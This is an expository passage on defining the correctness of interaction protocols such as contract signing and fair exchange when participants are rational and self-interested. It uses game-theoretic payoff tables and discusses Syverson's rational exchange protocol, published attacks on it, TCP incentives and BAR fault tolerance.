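# Correctness of interaction protocols when participants are rational and self-interested

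## Protocols, games and the usual meaning of correctness

An interaction protocol specifies what each participant should do at each step of an interaction, such as signing a contract, swapping digital goods, sharing a secret or agreeing on the order of payments in a ledger. Computer scientists usually call a protocol correct if the interaction ends in one of the ways its designer wants whenever certain participants follow the protocol, no matter what the others do. This definition leaves out a common kind of participant, who follows the protocol only until something else serves them better. Since the late 1990s, researchers in cryptography, distributed computing and game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide) have tried to work out what correctness should mean for such participants.

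### Signing a contract at a distance

Contract signing is a standard example. Alice and Bob, who are in different places, have agreed on the text of a contract, and each wants the other's signature. If Alice sends her signature first, Bob can keep it without sending his, which leaves Alice bound and Bob free. If Bob goes first, Alice can do the same to him.

*A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) sets two requirements for a contract-signing protocol. If both parties execute it properly, each should end up with the other's signature ("viability"). And nobody should be able to get the signature of a party who executes it properly without giving that party their own ("concurrency"). Even and Yacobi had already shown that no protocol can meet both requirements if it has an all-or-nothing message, one that takes the recipient from being unable to compute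 any bit of the signature to being able to compute all of it. Messages are sent one at a time, so one party gets a complete signature first and can stop before giving up their own.

Even and colleagues avoided this problem by having the parties reveal the secrets behind their signatures bit by bit, so that at every stage each needs roughly the same amount of computation to work out the rest of the other's secret alone. The guarantee is only approximate, and it assumes that Alice and Bob have computers of similar power. They also remarked that the problem becomes trivial with the active help of a trusted third party (TTP), an outsider whom everyone assumes to follow the protocol. A 1999 proof, cited in *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024), made a TTP seem unavoidable by showing that no protocol without one meets the usual definition of a fair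 exchange.

In *Defendable Security in Interaction Protocols*, Jamroga, Melissen and Schnoor compare two small protocols for signing a contract. In the naive protocol, Alice sends her signature to Bob and Bob replies with his. In the other, Alice sends her signature to a trusted third party (TTP), the TTP asks Bob for his, Bob sends it, and the TTP forwards each signature to the other party. Alice and Bob can quit either protocol at any moment. In the naive protocol, Bob can quit after receiving Alice's signature and keep it without giving his own. Quitting the protocol with the TTP gains nothing, because the TTP releases neither signature until it holds both. The drawback is that the TTP has to take part in every contract, which is why many practical designs involve it only when something goes wrong.

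### Runs, honesty and objectives

In this literature, an honest participant is one who follows the protocol's instructions. Any other behavior is a deviation, limited only by what the environment physically and logically allows. Bob can stop responding halfway through, but he cannot forge Alice's signature, because the analysis assumes that the cryptography is unbreakable. It also assumes that messages arrive safely. Jamroga and colleagues leave aside outside attackers who intercept, delay or forge messages, treating them as a separate question, though they grant that a complete analysis has to deal with both questions.

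Honesty here means following the protocol's rules. Jamroga, Melissen and Schnoor (2014), in *On Defendability of Security Properties*, treat it as largely independent of wanting the protocol to achieve its goal. For example, Bob may want the contract signed and still skip a step, while a program with no stake in the contract follows every instruction.

A run is one complete sequence of actions that the participants actually take. The objective of a protocol is the set of runs that its designer accepts as good. Both signing protocols have two natural objectives:

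- Fairness: both parties get the other's signature, or neither does.
- Effectiveness: both parties get the other's signature.

Every effective run is therefore fair. The converse is false, since a protocol in which nobody ever sends anything is fair but useless. Most of the difficulty in this field comes from requiring both fairness and effectiveness.

Fairness needs a more careful definition for goods other than signatures, because half of a data set is worth something. The formal definition in *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) requires that if an honest party does not receive the other's item, the other learns nothing non-trivial about the honest party's item. Under both definitions, whether a run is fair depends only on that run, and Jamroga and colleagues consider only objectives of this kind.

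### The same protocol as a game

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the strategies available to each of them, and payoffs. A strategy specifies what a player will do at every point where they have a choice, including points that the interaction may never reach. A strategy profile contains one strategy for each player, and if nobody acts at random, it determines exactly one run. Payoffs (or utilities) are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player.

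Protocols translate directly into games. Halpern's *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* treats a protocol as essentially a strategy, and a run as one play of a game. *A Formal Model of Rational Exchange* (Buttyán, Hubaux and Čapkun, 2003) represents an exchange protocol as one prescribed strategy for each party, and misbehaviour as choosing any other strategy.

Jamroga and colleagues give Alice and Bob the same tastes. Getting a signature without giving one is worth 3, the exchange is worth 2, no signatures at all is worth 1, and giving a signature without getting one is worth 0. They also boil each party's choices down to two: Sign, which means following the protocol, and Stop, which means quitting before sending a signature. The TTP has no choices to make. That gives these payoffs, with Alice's first in each pair:

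| Alice | Bob | Naive protocol | Protocol with TTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Stop | Sign | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Sign | Stop | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Sign | Sign | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Alice never gets 3 in the naive protocol, since Bob sends nothing until he has her signature.

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Checking each row gives the equilibria of the naive protocol. If both plan to sign, Bob gains by stopping (3 instead of 2). If Alice signs and Bob stops, Alice gains by stopping too (1 instead of 0). If Alice stops while Bob is ready to sign, Alice gains by signing (2 instead of 1). If both stop, Alice would drop from 1 to 0 by signing, and Bob would change nothing by planning to sign, because he has no signature to answer. So the only equilibrium is the one in which both stop. This outcome is fair but not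 effective, and each party gets 1 instead of the 2 that the exchange would have given them.

With the TTP, both parties signing is an equilibrium, because a party who quits only loses the exchange. Both stopping is also an equilibrium, because if Bob is not going to sign, Alice's signature stays with the TTP and has no effect. The TTP removes the reward for cheating but does not guarantee that anyone signs.

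The incentive to cheat in the naive protocol can also arise when participants move at the same time. *Game Theory and Logic for Non-repudiation Protocols and Attack Analysis* (Melissen, 2013) describes two competitors, Alice and Bob, who choose at the same moment whether to send each other useful or useless information. Useful information is worth 5,000 euros to the recipient and costs the sender 1,000. If both send useful information, each is 4,000 euros better off, and if both send useless information, neither gains or loses. But whatever Bob sends, Alice is 1,000 euros better off sending useless information, and the same is true for Bob, so both have a reason to cheat.

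### Correct whatever the others do

The usual definition of correctness does not involve these payoffs. A protocol is correct in the worst case if its objective holds in every run in which the designated honest parties follow the protocol. Whether it is correct therefore depends on which parties are chosen as honest.

The naive protocol is not fair when Alice is the only designated party, because Bob can stop even if Alice does everything right. It is fair when Bob is the only designated party, since he sends his signature only in answer to hers and always sends it. The other protocol is fair with the TTP as the only designated party, whatever Alice and Bob do. Effectiveness holds in either protocol only if every party is designated, because one silent party is enough to prevent it. The 1985 viability condition included this requirement, as it concerned only proper executions.

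In a closely related definition, which uses strategies instead of instructions, the participants who support the goal must have a strategy that achieves it against every possible strategy of the others. Melissen calls this the classical requirement and finds it very pessimistic, since it treats the others as if their only aim were to break the goal.

The pessimism is useful because the analyst need not know what the participants want, and the guarantee holds even against those who are malicious, incompetent or bribed. Checking is also simple in principle, since the analyst only has to determine whether every run in which the designated parties follow the protocol meets the objective.

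### Too strong and too weak

Jamroga and colleagues object that this definition can be too strong. Under it, a protocol is incorrect if any run breaks the goal, even a run that requires somebody to act against their own interests. Suppose Bob runs a business and would lose his reputation by cheating, so that keeping Alice's signature without replying is worth 1 to him instead of 3. Once he has her signature, replying is worth more to him (2) than not replying (1). The naive protocol still fails the worst-case test for fairness with Alice as the designated party, because of a run that Bob has no reason to bring about. Brice and colleagues give the example of ride-sharing apps, which act as a third party between driver and traveller. Neither has to trust the company itself, because both know that it would lose its business if it cheated.

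The strength of this objection depends on how well the designer knows Bob. If Bob is about to close his business and leave town, he has no reason to protect his reputation, and the worst-case verdict is correct.

The definition can also be too weak, because it takes the behaviour of the designated parties for granted. Suppose that Alice and Bob have their original payoffs and are both designated as honest. The naive protocol is then trivially correct for effectiveness, since the only run that counts is the one in which both sign. Yet Alice and Bob will not produce that run. Bob prefers to keep Alice's signature and send nothing. Alice prefers the exchange to every other way the protocol can end, so she fully supports the goal. But her only strategy that could lead to the exchange is to sign first, and she should never do that against a Bob with these payoffs. This is the case that Jamroga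 and colleagues have in mind, where a goal can be reached only through a strategy that its supporters should not choose.

Melissen concludes that the classical requirement is "neither necessary nor sufficient" once we have even a weak idea of what drives the participants. Jamroga and colleagues propose requiring the objective only in rational runs, and they leave the notion of rationality open as a parameter. We can then no longer judge each run by itself, because whether Bob's silence is rational depends on what he would have got in runs where he replied. Brice and colleagues make the same point about fairness, and warn that the general methods for reasoning about whole sets of runs are often impractically slow.

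### Where the question came from

The problem of self-interested participants first got its own name in research on exchange protocols. Syverson (1998), in *Weakly Secret Bit Commitment*, proposed what he called rational exchange, which uses no third party and arranges incentives so that self-interested parties would rather finish than cheat. Buttyán and colleagues took up the idea because they worked on wireless networks without fixed infrastructure, where a device often cannot reach a third party in time, or at all.

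Cryptographers met the same problem in secret sharing. In Adi Shamir's classic scheme, a dealer splits a secret into shares so that any group of a given size, say five, can reconstruct it. Suppose exactly five people meet, and each wants to learn the secret but would rather the others did not. According to *Rational Secret Sharing Revisited*, it is not even a Nash equilibrium for everyone to reveal their share. Anyone who withholds a share still sees the other four and can reconstruct the secret, while the others have only four shares and cannot.

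In distributed computing, the study of systems made up of many communicating machines, researchers worried about crashed processes, lost messages and delays. As Halpern observed, they had paid little attention to what the participants might want, while game theorists had paid little attention to failures. Later work considered both. *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025) traces one such line of research to the BAR model, named after its three kinds of participant. Byzantine participants may do anything, altruistic ones follow the protocol regardless, and rational ones follow it if they have sufficient incentive.

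Blockchains have since made large sums of money depend on this question. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, participants called validators agree on one ordered log of transactions, and the usual analysis guarantees safety as long as fewer than a third of them are Byzantine and the rest are honest. But validators take part for profit. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (2026) points out that the honest supermajority can disappear without any validator turning malicious, because deviating has become more profitable than following the protocol. The usual guarantee then no longer applies.

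## Writing a protocol down as a game

The games for signing a contract gave Alice and Bob two options each, to sign or to stop. This was enough to show why Bob keeps Alice's signature, but real participants can also wait, send messages in the wrong order, or reuse a message where it does not belong. Turning a protocol into a game requires deciding who the players are, what each can do besides following instructions, what each knows at the time, which runs count as complete, and what each complete run is worth to each player. Buttyán and colleagues defined these for two-party exchanges and used the definitions to prove that nobody gains by cheating in Syverson's rational exchange protocol. In 2008 other researchers published three ways to cheat in it, using moves that the game did not contain.

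### Players and moves

An extensive game represents the protocol as a tree. At each fork, one player chooses a branch, and each path from the root to an end point is a complete run of the protocol. The players are the two parties, the trusted third party (TTP) if the protocol has one, and the communication network.

The TTP and the network count as players even though neither has any choices. The TTP can only follow its instructions, and a reliable network can only deliver every message it holds. Buttyán and colleagues include the TTP because the parties' payoffs often depend on what it has received, and the network because its deliveries mark when players learn what the others have done. To study an unreliable network, an analyst then only has to give the network more options.

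In each round, every party that has not quit makes one move, and then the network delivers the messages. The parties move in a fixed order, but nobody sees anyone else's message before delivery, so the moves are effectively simultaneous. The game ends when every party has quit. If some party never quits, the run is infinite, and it also counts as an outcome.

On each turn a party can quit, do nothing, or send messages. The messages must be compatible with the protocol, meaning that some participant who follows the protocol would accept them at some point. Buttyán and colleagues wanted this restriction to exclude interactions that have nothing to do with the protocol, such as sending random noise. A party can still cheat by sending the right messages at the wrong time, or by sending compatible messages other than those the protocol requires.

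Each message also has a condition specifying what a player must already hold to send it. For example, Bob can send a message with Alice's signature on it only if he has received that signature before. The game represents cryptography only through these conditions. Buttyán and colleagues derived them by hand and acknowledged that doing so could introduce errors.

They also ruled out a party taking part in several runs of the protocol at once, and eavesdropping on or altering messages between other parties. An earlier version of the analysis, Buttyán, Hubaux and Čapkun's *A Formal Analysis of Syverson's Rational Exchange Protocol* (2002), described the players' permitted moves without mentioning either restriction.

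### What players know and what they want

A party knows whether it is still active, which round it is, and which messages it has sent and received, listed with their dates. This list is empty when the game begins. If two different histories leave Alice with the same knowledge, her strategy must prescribe the same action in both. Suppose she has sent her signature to the TTP and heard nothing back. She does not know whether Bob has quit or is only waiting, so her next action cannot depend on which is true.

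*Game Modeling of Blockchain Protocols* (Rain, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) uses game trees in which every player sees all earlier moves and no two players move at once. These restrictions make the trees easier to check by computer, but the analyst has to pick an order of moves that the real protocol may not have.

For the payoffs, each party owns one item and wants the other's. Write u⁺ for what the other party's item is worth to you and u⁻ for what your own is worth to you. Your payoff is u⁺ if you get the other item, minus u⁻ if you lose control of your own. There are four possible results:

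- getting without giving: u⁺
- exchanging: u⁺ − u⁻
- neither getting nor giving: 0
- giving without getting: −u⁻

The analyst does not need exact figures, only that u⁺ > u⁻ > 0, since otherwise there would be no reason to trade. The payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 that Jamroga and colleagues gave Alice and Bob fit this pattern, with u⁺ = 2, u⁻ = 1 and 1 added to every payoff.

Rain and colleagues also measure payoffs relative to each player's starting position. A buyer who pays a fair price for goods gets a tiny positive payoff, because the model assumes the goods are worth slightly more to the buyer than the price, rather than a large negative payoff for the money spent.

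### Syverson's protocol

Suppose Alice sells investment advice that is useful for a few days, and Bob wants to buy it. They have no trusted third party, so whoever goes first risks getting nothing in return.

Syverson got around this with a commitment that stays secret only for a limited time. In an ordinary commitment, Alice fixes a value without revealing it and cannot change it later. With Syverson's kind, anyone can recover the value without Alice's help, but only after a computation of roughly known length.

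One way to build it is a time-lock puzzle, invented by Rivest, Shamir and Wagner. The puzzle is to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number whose two prime factors Alice knows. The final result hides the secret, and the factors give Alice a shortcut to that result. Bob has to do all the squarings one after another, because each uses the previous result. He can save time with a faster computer, but apparently not by using more computers.

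The protocol has three messages.

1. The offer: Alice picks a random key and encrypts the advice with it. She sends Bob a description of the advice, the encrypted advice and a temporary commitment to the key, all under her signature.
2. The payment: Bob checks the signature and the description. If he is satisfied, he sends his payment together with a copy of the offer, under his own signature.
3. The key: Alice checks what she has received and sends Bob the key together with a copy of his payment message, again under her signature.

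Bob can then decrypt the advice. Since each message contains a copy of the one before, Alice can prove that Bob received her offer only by showing that he paid, and Bob can use the key message to prove that he paid only by showing that Alice sent the key.

Bob could refuse to pay and open the commitment himself by computation. Syverson therefore meant the protocol for cheap goods that aren't worth the computation, or for goods that lose their value while Bob is computing. Alice could encrypt garbage instead of advice, but Bob would discover this when he opened the commitment, and he could take her signed offer to a judge. If the penalty is much larger than the price, cheating is not in her interest.

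Alice could also take the payment and be slow to send the key. Syverson answered that she would gain nothing and would damage her reputation. Timestamps would expose the delay, but they would bring back the trusted third party that the protocol was meant to avoid. A fourth message in which Bob confirms prompt delivery would also help, but Bob has no particular reason to send it.

### Why cheating gains nothing

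Buttyán and colleagues adapted their payoffs to this protocol in two ways. The value of the advice to Bob falls each round and reaches zero before he can open the commitment, and Alice incurs a penalty if she sends garbage.

Suppose the price is 4, the advice cost Alice 1 to produce, it is worth 6 to Bob if he gets the key in the third round, and the penalty is 50. The game can then end in these ways:

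| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no offer | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine offer, Bob does not pay | −1 | 0 |
| Genuine offer, Bob pays, Alice keeps the key | 3 | −4 |
| Genuine offer, Bob pays, Alice sends the key | 3 | 2 |
| Garbage offer, Bob does not pay | −50 | 0 |
| Garbage offer, Bob pays | −46 | −4 |

If both follow the protocol, Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 2. Alice could do better only by getting the payment without losing either the 1 or the 50. But Bob pays only in reply to an offer that Alice has signed, so she has lost the 1 if the offer is genuine and owes the 50 if it is garbage. The proof assumes that she cannot make a fake that fits the description.

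Bob could do better only by getting the key without paying or before the third round. Alice sends the key only after she has the payment, and she can't send it before the third round. If Bob opens the commitment himself, the advice is worthless by the time he finishes. So neither can gain by deviating alone, and the protocol is "rational" as Buttyán and colleagues define it: the prescribed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and neither party prefers another equilibrium.

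The result depends on when Alice loses her 1. In the model, she loses it when she sends the offer, even though Bob cannot read the advice yet. This makes sense if producing the advice took her effort. If she lost nothing until Bob could read the advice, she would get 4 by keeping the key and 3 by sending it, so she would keep it. Bob would also cheat if the advice kept its value, because he could open the commitment and get something worth 6 for free. Buttyán and colleagues advise against using the protocol in either situation.

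Even when all the assumptions hold, Alice gets 3 whether or not she sends the key. This tie is enough for a Nash equilibrium, but it is less reassuring for Bob, who has already paid. Alcaide Raya (2008), in *Rational Exchange Protocols*, points out that Alice could threaten to keep the key, and that Bob would then be safer not paying. Both parties quitting at the start is also an equilibrium, though it is worse for both. Alice's reputation would give her a reason to send the key, but the game does not include it.

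### When messages can arrive late

So far, the network has delivered every message in the round it was sent. Buttyán and colleagues drop this assumption by letting the network deliver any subset of the messages it holds, and the rest later or never. They also fix how long each party waits before giving up, and require the protocol to be rational for every possible behavior of the network.

Syverson's protocol fails this test. Suppose Alice and Bob both follow it, but the network delays the key until Bob gives up. Bob has paid and has nothing, so his payoff is −4. He would have done better to quit at the start, so following the protocol is no longer his best response to an honest Alice.

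This test assumes that Alice and Bob are self-interested but lets the network do anything. It therefore counts a network that loses one message in a million as failing Bob, just like a useless one. If Bob knew the probability p that the key arrives on time, he could instead calculate his expected payoff from paying. With the numbers above, this is 6p − 4, which is positive when p is greater than two thirds. Alcaide Raya similarly criticizes the original model because it cannot distinguish a network that delivers 99% of messages from a very bad one.

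Buttyán and colleagues concluded that the protocol might suit neighboring wireless devices, which can expect messages to arrive within a known time, but not distant ones. They left open whether any exchange protocol could be rational over an unreliable network.

Syverson had also sketched a longer protocol in which a lost message can do less harm. Both sides encrypt their goods, and each new message lets its recipient decrypt the other side's goods faster. In his example, the goods are useful for about three days. Bob would need four days to open Alice's goods after the first message, and Alice would need one day to open Bob's after the second. The next three messages cut the time to four hours for Bob, forty minutes for Alice and one minute for Bob, and the sixth reveals Bob's key. Losing the fifth message would delay Bob by a few hours, but losing the third would leave him needing four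 days to open goods that are useful for only about three.

### Fair protocols are rational, but not the other way round

The same model can express fairness towards an honest party. Buttyán and colleagues proved that every fair protocol is also rational if it meets three more conditions:

- It is effective when both parties follow it.
- It is closed for gains: whenever one party gets the other's item, the other loses control of it.
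- Backing out is safe, so a party who quits at the start without doing anything loses nothing.

They say that every exchange protocol they know of meets the last two.

To prove this, suppose both parties follow an effective protocol, so each gets u⁺ − u⁻. Alice can do better only by getting Bob's item and keeping her own, for a payoff of u⁺. If she had a strategy that achieved this against an honest Bob, then Bob would also have her item, by fairness. But then she would have lost control of it, because the protocol is closed for gains. So she has no such strategy, and by the same argument neither does Bob.

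It remains to show that neither party would prefer another equilibrium. Alice could prefer one only if it gave her Bob's item while she kept her own. Bob's payoff would then be negative, and he could get zero by quitting at the start, so this outcome cannot be an equilibrium.

Syverson's protocol shows that a rational protocol need not be fair. It is rational over a reliable network, but Alice can take Bob's payment and keep the key. An honest party in a rational protocol can still lose out to someone who acts against their own interest or has no preference either way.

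### Three attacks on Syverson's protocol

In *Cryptanalysis of Syverson's Rational Exchange Protocol* (2008), Alcaide, Estevez Tapiador and colleagues reported weaknesses that Syverson and later analysts had missed. Alcaide Raya's thesis details three attacks, all of which exploit the fact that Alice's offer does not identify its intended recipient.

In the simplest attack, Alice sends Bob an offer and Bob forwards it to Carol, pretending to be Alice. Carol sees a valid signature and a good description, so she sends her payment, and Bob disappears with it. The payment has to be something Bob can spend, such as digital cash. By the time Carol opens the commitment, the advice is worthless. She can show a judge Alice's signed offer, but Alice can truthfully say that she never dealt with Carol. The model misses this attack because its game has only two parties and one run, so it includes neither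 Carol nor the money Bob takes from her.

Bob can also resell something he bought honestly. Alcaide Raya's example is an access code for a televised football match. Bob buys the code from Alice, then sends Alice's old offer to Carol, takes Carol's payment and forwards Alice's old key message. Carol can now watch the match. But the key message contains Bob's payment instead of hers, so she has no proof that she paid, and Alice could accuse her of watching without a license. The attack does not need the two runs to overlap. It cannot occur in the model because every player's list of messages is empty at the start of a run, so Bob cannot use anything he learned in an earlier run.

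In the remaining attack, Alice sends Bob garbage, he takes her to court, and she pays the penalty. She then sends the same signed garbage to other customers and collects their payments. When they complain, she says they must have got the offer from Bob, and the court cannot punish her twice for the same offense. With the numbers above, Alice loses 46 on Bob and gains 4 from each later victim, so she comes out ahead after twelve of them. The model subtracts 50 from her payoff in every run in which she sends garbage, but whether she pays the penalty depends on what each victim can prove.

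Alcaide Raya attributes the oversight to the model starting each run with no record of earlier ones and to the lack of any test of whether an offer is new. Attacks that reuse old or diverted messages were already well known. Syverson's *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* had classified them by where the message comes from and where it ends up.

None of the three attacks involves eavesdropping or altering messages, the other kind of behavior that Buttyán and colleagues ruled out. Bob gets the offer from Alice herself and passes it on unchanged. Ruling out eavesdropping hides a different problem in the protocol as Syverson wrote it. The key message contains the key, a copy of the payment and a copy of the encrypted advice, so anyone who reads it on its way to Bob gets the advice for free.

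Alcaide Raya repairs the protocol by including Bob's name in the offer that Alice signs. Carol will then reject an offer addressed to Bob, so Alice has to sign new garbage for each victim, and each signature is a new offense. Alcaide Raya checked the repair with BAN logic, a formal system for deriving what participants may believe about the messages they receive. The proof shows that old messages no longer pass as new ones. But it assumes that each participant runs only one session at a time, so it does not rule out attacks that mix messages from simultaneous sessions.

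### Moves that models leave out

Omissions like these are common in hand-built models. Rain and colleagues found some in models of Lightning, a system for making Bitcoin payments without recording each one on the blockchain. Two users lock money in a shared channel and keep updating how much belongs to each. To close the channel, they can agree on a final division, or one of them can publish the latest one. If one user cheats by publishing an outdated division that was more favorable to them, the other can prove it is outdated and take the cheat's money.

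An earlier model of closing a channel had 221 nodes, or points in the game tree. When Rain and colleagues generated the tree by computer from a systematic list of options, it had 2,131. Among other things, the smaller tree left out Bob's option to answer Alice's proposed division with one of his own. In this case, the omissions did not change the conclusion about security.

Adding every possible move is not practical either. Rain and colleagues' model of a Lightning payment that passes through several users has 21,688 nodes for three players and more than 144 million for four. Modelers have to leave things out, and the useful question is whether a missing move could make cheating pay. Four kinds deserve a check:

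- Delay. Rain and colleagues give every player the option of doing nothing at every node, which they call "ghosting". The network may need the same option, and the model should state how long honest parties wait and what they do when time runs out.
- Parallel and repeated sessions. Players should remember messages from earlier sessions. The analyst should also ask whether a message from one session would pass in another, and whether somebody outside the exchange could be the victim.
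- Side payments. When payoffs count only the two items, nobody can pay a player to misbehave. In Syverson's protocol, Alice gets 3 whether or not she sends the key, so a rival of Bob's could get her to keep it for one cent. Fairness does not solve this, because an outsider who offers a party more than u⁺ − u⁻ can make it worthwhile to abandon a fair exchange. People who bribe blockchain miners to leave out a transaction are using the same move.
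- Stakes held outside the protocol. These include reputations, court penalties and market prices. If a protocol depends on a penalty, the model should include what the victim has to prove to have it enforced. Prices are harder to include because they change without anybody choosing to change them, so they do not fit a game in which every move belongs to a player with goals. Rain and colleagues propose branches that open only under certain conditions, for example when the collateral behind a loan or a token falls below a set value.

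## Two definitions of correctness for self-interested participants

A designer who has modeled a protocol as a game can ask whether self-interested participants will reach its objective and whether they will follow its instructions. Researchers have based a definition of correctness on each question. The two questions have different answers even for the small protocols that Alice and Bob use to sign a contract.

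### Reaching the objective

Jamroga and colleagues call a protocol correct if every rational way of playing it meets the objective. Their formal definition uses four things:

- Γ, the game frame, which consists of the players and their strategies but no payoffs. Σ stands for the set of all its strategy profiles.
- u, the payoffs of all the players.
- γ, the objective, written as the set of strategy profiles that lead to acceptable runs.
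- SC, a solution concept, which is a rule that takes a game and returns the profiles that count as rational. The rule could, for example, return all the Nash equilibria.

The protocol is correct for γ under SC if

SC(Γ, u) ⊆ γ,

which means that every rational profile lies in the objective. If the rule returns no profiles at all, the protocol is correct only if γ = Σ, so that every profile meets the objective, rational or not.

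The usual worst-case definition is the special case in which SC returns every profile where the designated honest parties follow the protocol, whatever the others do. The condition then requires the objective to hold whenever those parties are honest. If SC returns fewer profiles, the condition is easier to meet, as long as SC returns at least one.

With Nash equilibrium as the solution concept and the original payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the only equilibrium of the naive protocol is for both participants to stop. The protocol is therefore correct for fairness but not for effectiveness, so a designer should check both.

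The protocol with a trusted third party (TTP) has two equilibria, one where both parties sign and one where both stop. Both are fair, so the protocol is also correct for fairness. But it isn't correct for effectiveness either, since one of its equilibria ends without a contract. This may seem too strict, since the protocol works well when both parties use it.

The definition does address the complaint that worst-case correctness is too strong. If Bob would lose his reputation by cheating, as in the earlier example, the naive protocol has an equilibrium where both parties sign and another where both stop. Both are fair, so the protocol is correct for fairness even if we don't assume that Bob is honest.

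Players may also use mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each of their plans. Jamroga and colleagues then require the objective to hold in everything that can happen with positive probability when the players are rational. With the original payoffs, the naive protocol gains equilibria in which Alice stops and Bob would sign with probability at most one half if she signed. The result is still fair, because Bob signs only in reply to Alice.

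For simplicity, Jamroga and colleagues list only two profiles as fair, one in which both players stop and one in which both sign. Their list omits the profile in which Alice stops and Bob is ready to sign, even though nobody receives anything in that run. With this list, the naive protocol would fail for fairness as soon as players could randomize. The analyst therefore has to judge the runs that the strategies produce rather than the strategies themselves.

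### Following the instructions

Much of the work on rational exchange, and on cryptography for self-interested parties, uses another test. Write s* for the prescribed profile, in which every participant follows the protocol. The protocol is self-enforcing if

s* ∈ SC(Γ, u).

Under Nash equilibrium, a protocol is self-enforcing when nobody gains by being the only one to deviate from it. Unlike correctness, which depends on all the rational profiles, self-enforcement depends on a single profile and doesn't involve the objective γ.

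The naive protocol is not self-enforcing, because Bob gets 3 instead of 2 by keeping Alice's signature. The protocol with the TTP is self-enforcing, because a party who quits gets 1 instead of 2. It also meets Buttyán and colleagues' extra condition for rational exchange, that neither party prefers another equilibrium, because the only other equilibrium is for both to stop, which is worse for both.

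*Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Soria-Comas and Ciobotaru, 2015) adds the condition that every participant must get a positive payoff, on a scale where staying out of the protocol is worth 0, since otherwise nobody would join. This is slightly too strict for an auction, where the losing bidders get exactly 0. *Co-Utility* answers that bidders can still expect to gain on average, because each might win.

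Their example of a protocol that is not self-enforcing is part of TCP, which computers use to send data over the Internet. A sender that follows TCP slowly increases its speed until the network becomes congested, and then cuts it sharply. Suppose Alice and Bob send data through the same router, and each can use either a proper version of TCP or one that always sends at full speed. The bandwidth they get, with Alice's first in each pair, is:

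| | Bob slows down | Bob never slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Alice slows down | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Alice never slows down | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

If both slow down, either can get 3 instead of 2 by switching to full speed, so it is not an equilibrium for both to follow TCP. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues describe full speed as better whatever the other does. With these numbers, though, if the other sends at full speed, slowing down and sending at full speed both give a payoff of 1. It is therefore also an equilibrium for one to slow down while the other sends at full speed and gets 3.

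Cryptographers have used a similar test for protocols in which two parties gradually reveal their items. Jamroga and colleagues describe the version by Asharov, Canetti and Hazay, in which each party decides in every round whether to continue or abort, and tries to guess the other's item. The best result for a party is to guess correctly while the other guesses wrongly. The protocol is fair if never aborting is an equilibrium for parties with limited computing power. Asharov and colleagues proved that no protocol can be both fair in this sense and effective. Some protocols are fair but not effective, and some of these do not meet the traditional cryptographic definition of fairness.

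Self-enforcement is harder to define when a protocol leaves some choices open. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) treats such a protocol as a description of a possibly infinite set of strategy profiles. It requires every such profile to be an equilibrium, so that no participant gains by deviating, however a programmer fills in the open choices.

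*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) gives an example of an open choice that selfish participants can misuse. In some protocols for keeping identical copies of a service on several computers, each participant normally passes on a signed copy of a request, but may send a timeout message instead if it has waited too long, so that the group doesn't get stuck. A selfish participant can send the timeout message every time, and the others will find it hard to prove that it was inappropriate. The paper's solution is to balance the resources needed for the two messages, so that nobody has a reason to choose the wrong one.

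### What each definition is good for

Under Nash equilibrium and the original payoffs, the verdicts on the two signing protocols are:

| | Naive protocol | Protocol with TTP |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibria | both stop | both stop; both sign |
| Correct for fairness | yes | yes |
| Correct for effectiveness | no | no |
| Self-enforcing | no | yes |

Self-enforcement is useful when giving or taking advice. If Alice's lawyer tells her to use the protocol with the TTP, and she believes that Bob will use it properly, she has no reason to do anything else. But stable advice can still be bad. A protocol in which both parties do nothing would be self-enforcing in either game. The extra condition from Buttyán and colleagues rules this out when there is a TTP, since both parties prefer the equilibrium in which they sign. It doesn't rule it out in the naive game, where doing nothing is the only equilibrium,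 which is why Buttyán and colleagues define effectiveness as a separate property.

Aiyer and colleagues built a service in which computers back up one another's files, for groups such as the students in a dormitory. They distinguish protocols whose guarantees hold under every rational deviation from protocols that rational participants have an interest in following exactly. The first definition is weaker, because it lets participants take shortcuts as long as the guarantees still hold. It is enough for someone who cares only about the result, such as the owner of the files, who only needs to get them back.

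Jamroga and colleagues point out that a protocol could be correct under their definition even if its participants reach the objective only by deviating from the protocol. They remark that such a protocol would arguably be badly designed.

Aiyer and colleagues also state that every protocol of the stricter kind belongs to the weaker kind. This relies on their assumption that all rational participants will follow a protocol if it offers a Nash equilibrium, which leaves no deviations to survive. Without that assumption, the protocol with the TTP is a counterexample, because it is self-enforcing but not correct for effectiveness. The assumption rules out the case where Alice and Bob both stop, since the protocol prescribes signing.

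Aiyer and colleagues also assume that participants follow the protocol when they have nothing to gain either way, since deviating takes some effort. Under this assumption, Alice would send Bob the key in Syverson's protocol, even though she gets 3 whether or not she sends it.

Whether self-enforcement is enough therefore depends on whether publishing a protocol makes people expect each other to follow it. Jamroga and colleagues doubt that it does. They object to the definition of rational exchange because they see no clear reason why parties who choose separately would arrive at the equilibrium that is best for them or, in many protocols, at any equilibrium. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues would keep a general notion of equilibrium and use the protocol to select one. They admit that the general notion does not determine which equilibrium will emerge, but they warn that a stricter one might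 exclude results that everybody prefers.

The doubt is easier to set aside when everyone installs the same software and would have to rewrite it to deviate. It is harder to set aside when two strangers sign a contract, because each may suspect that the other has lost interest.

### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

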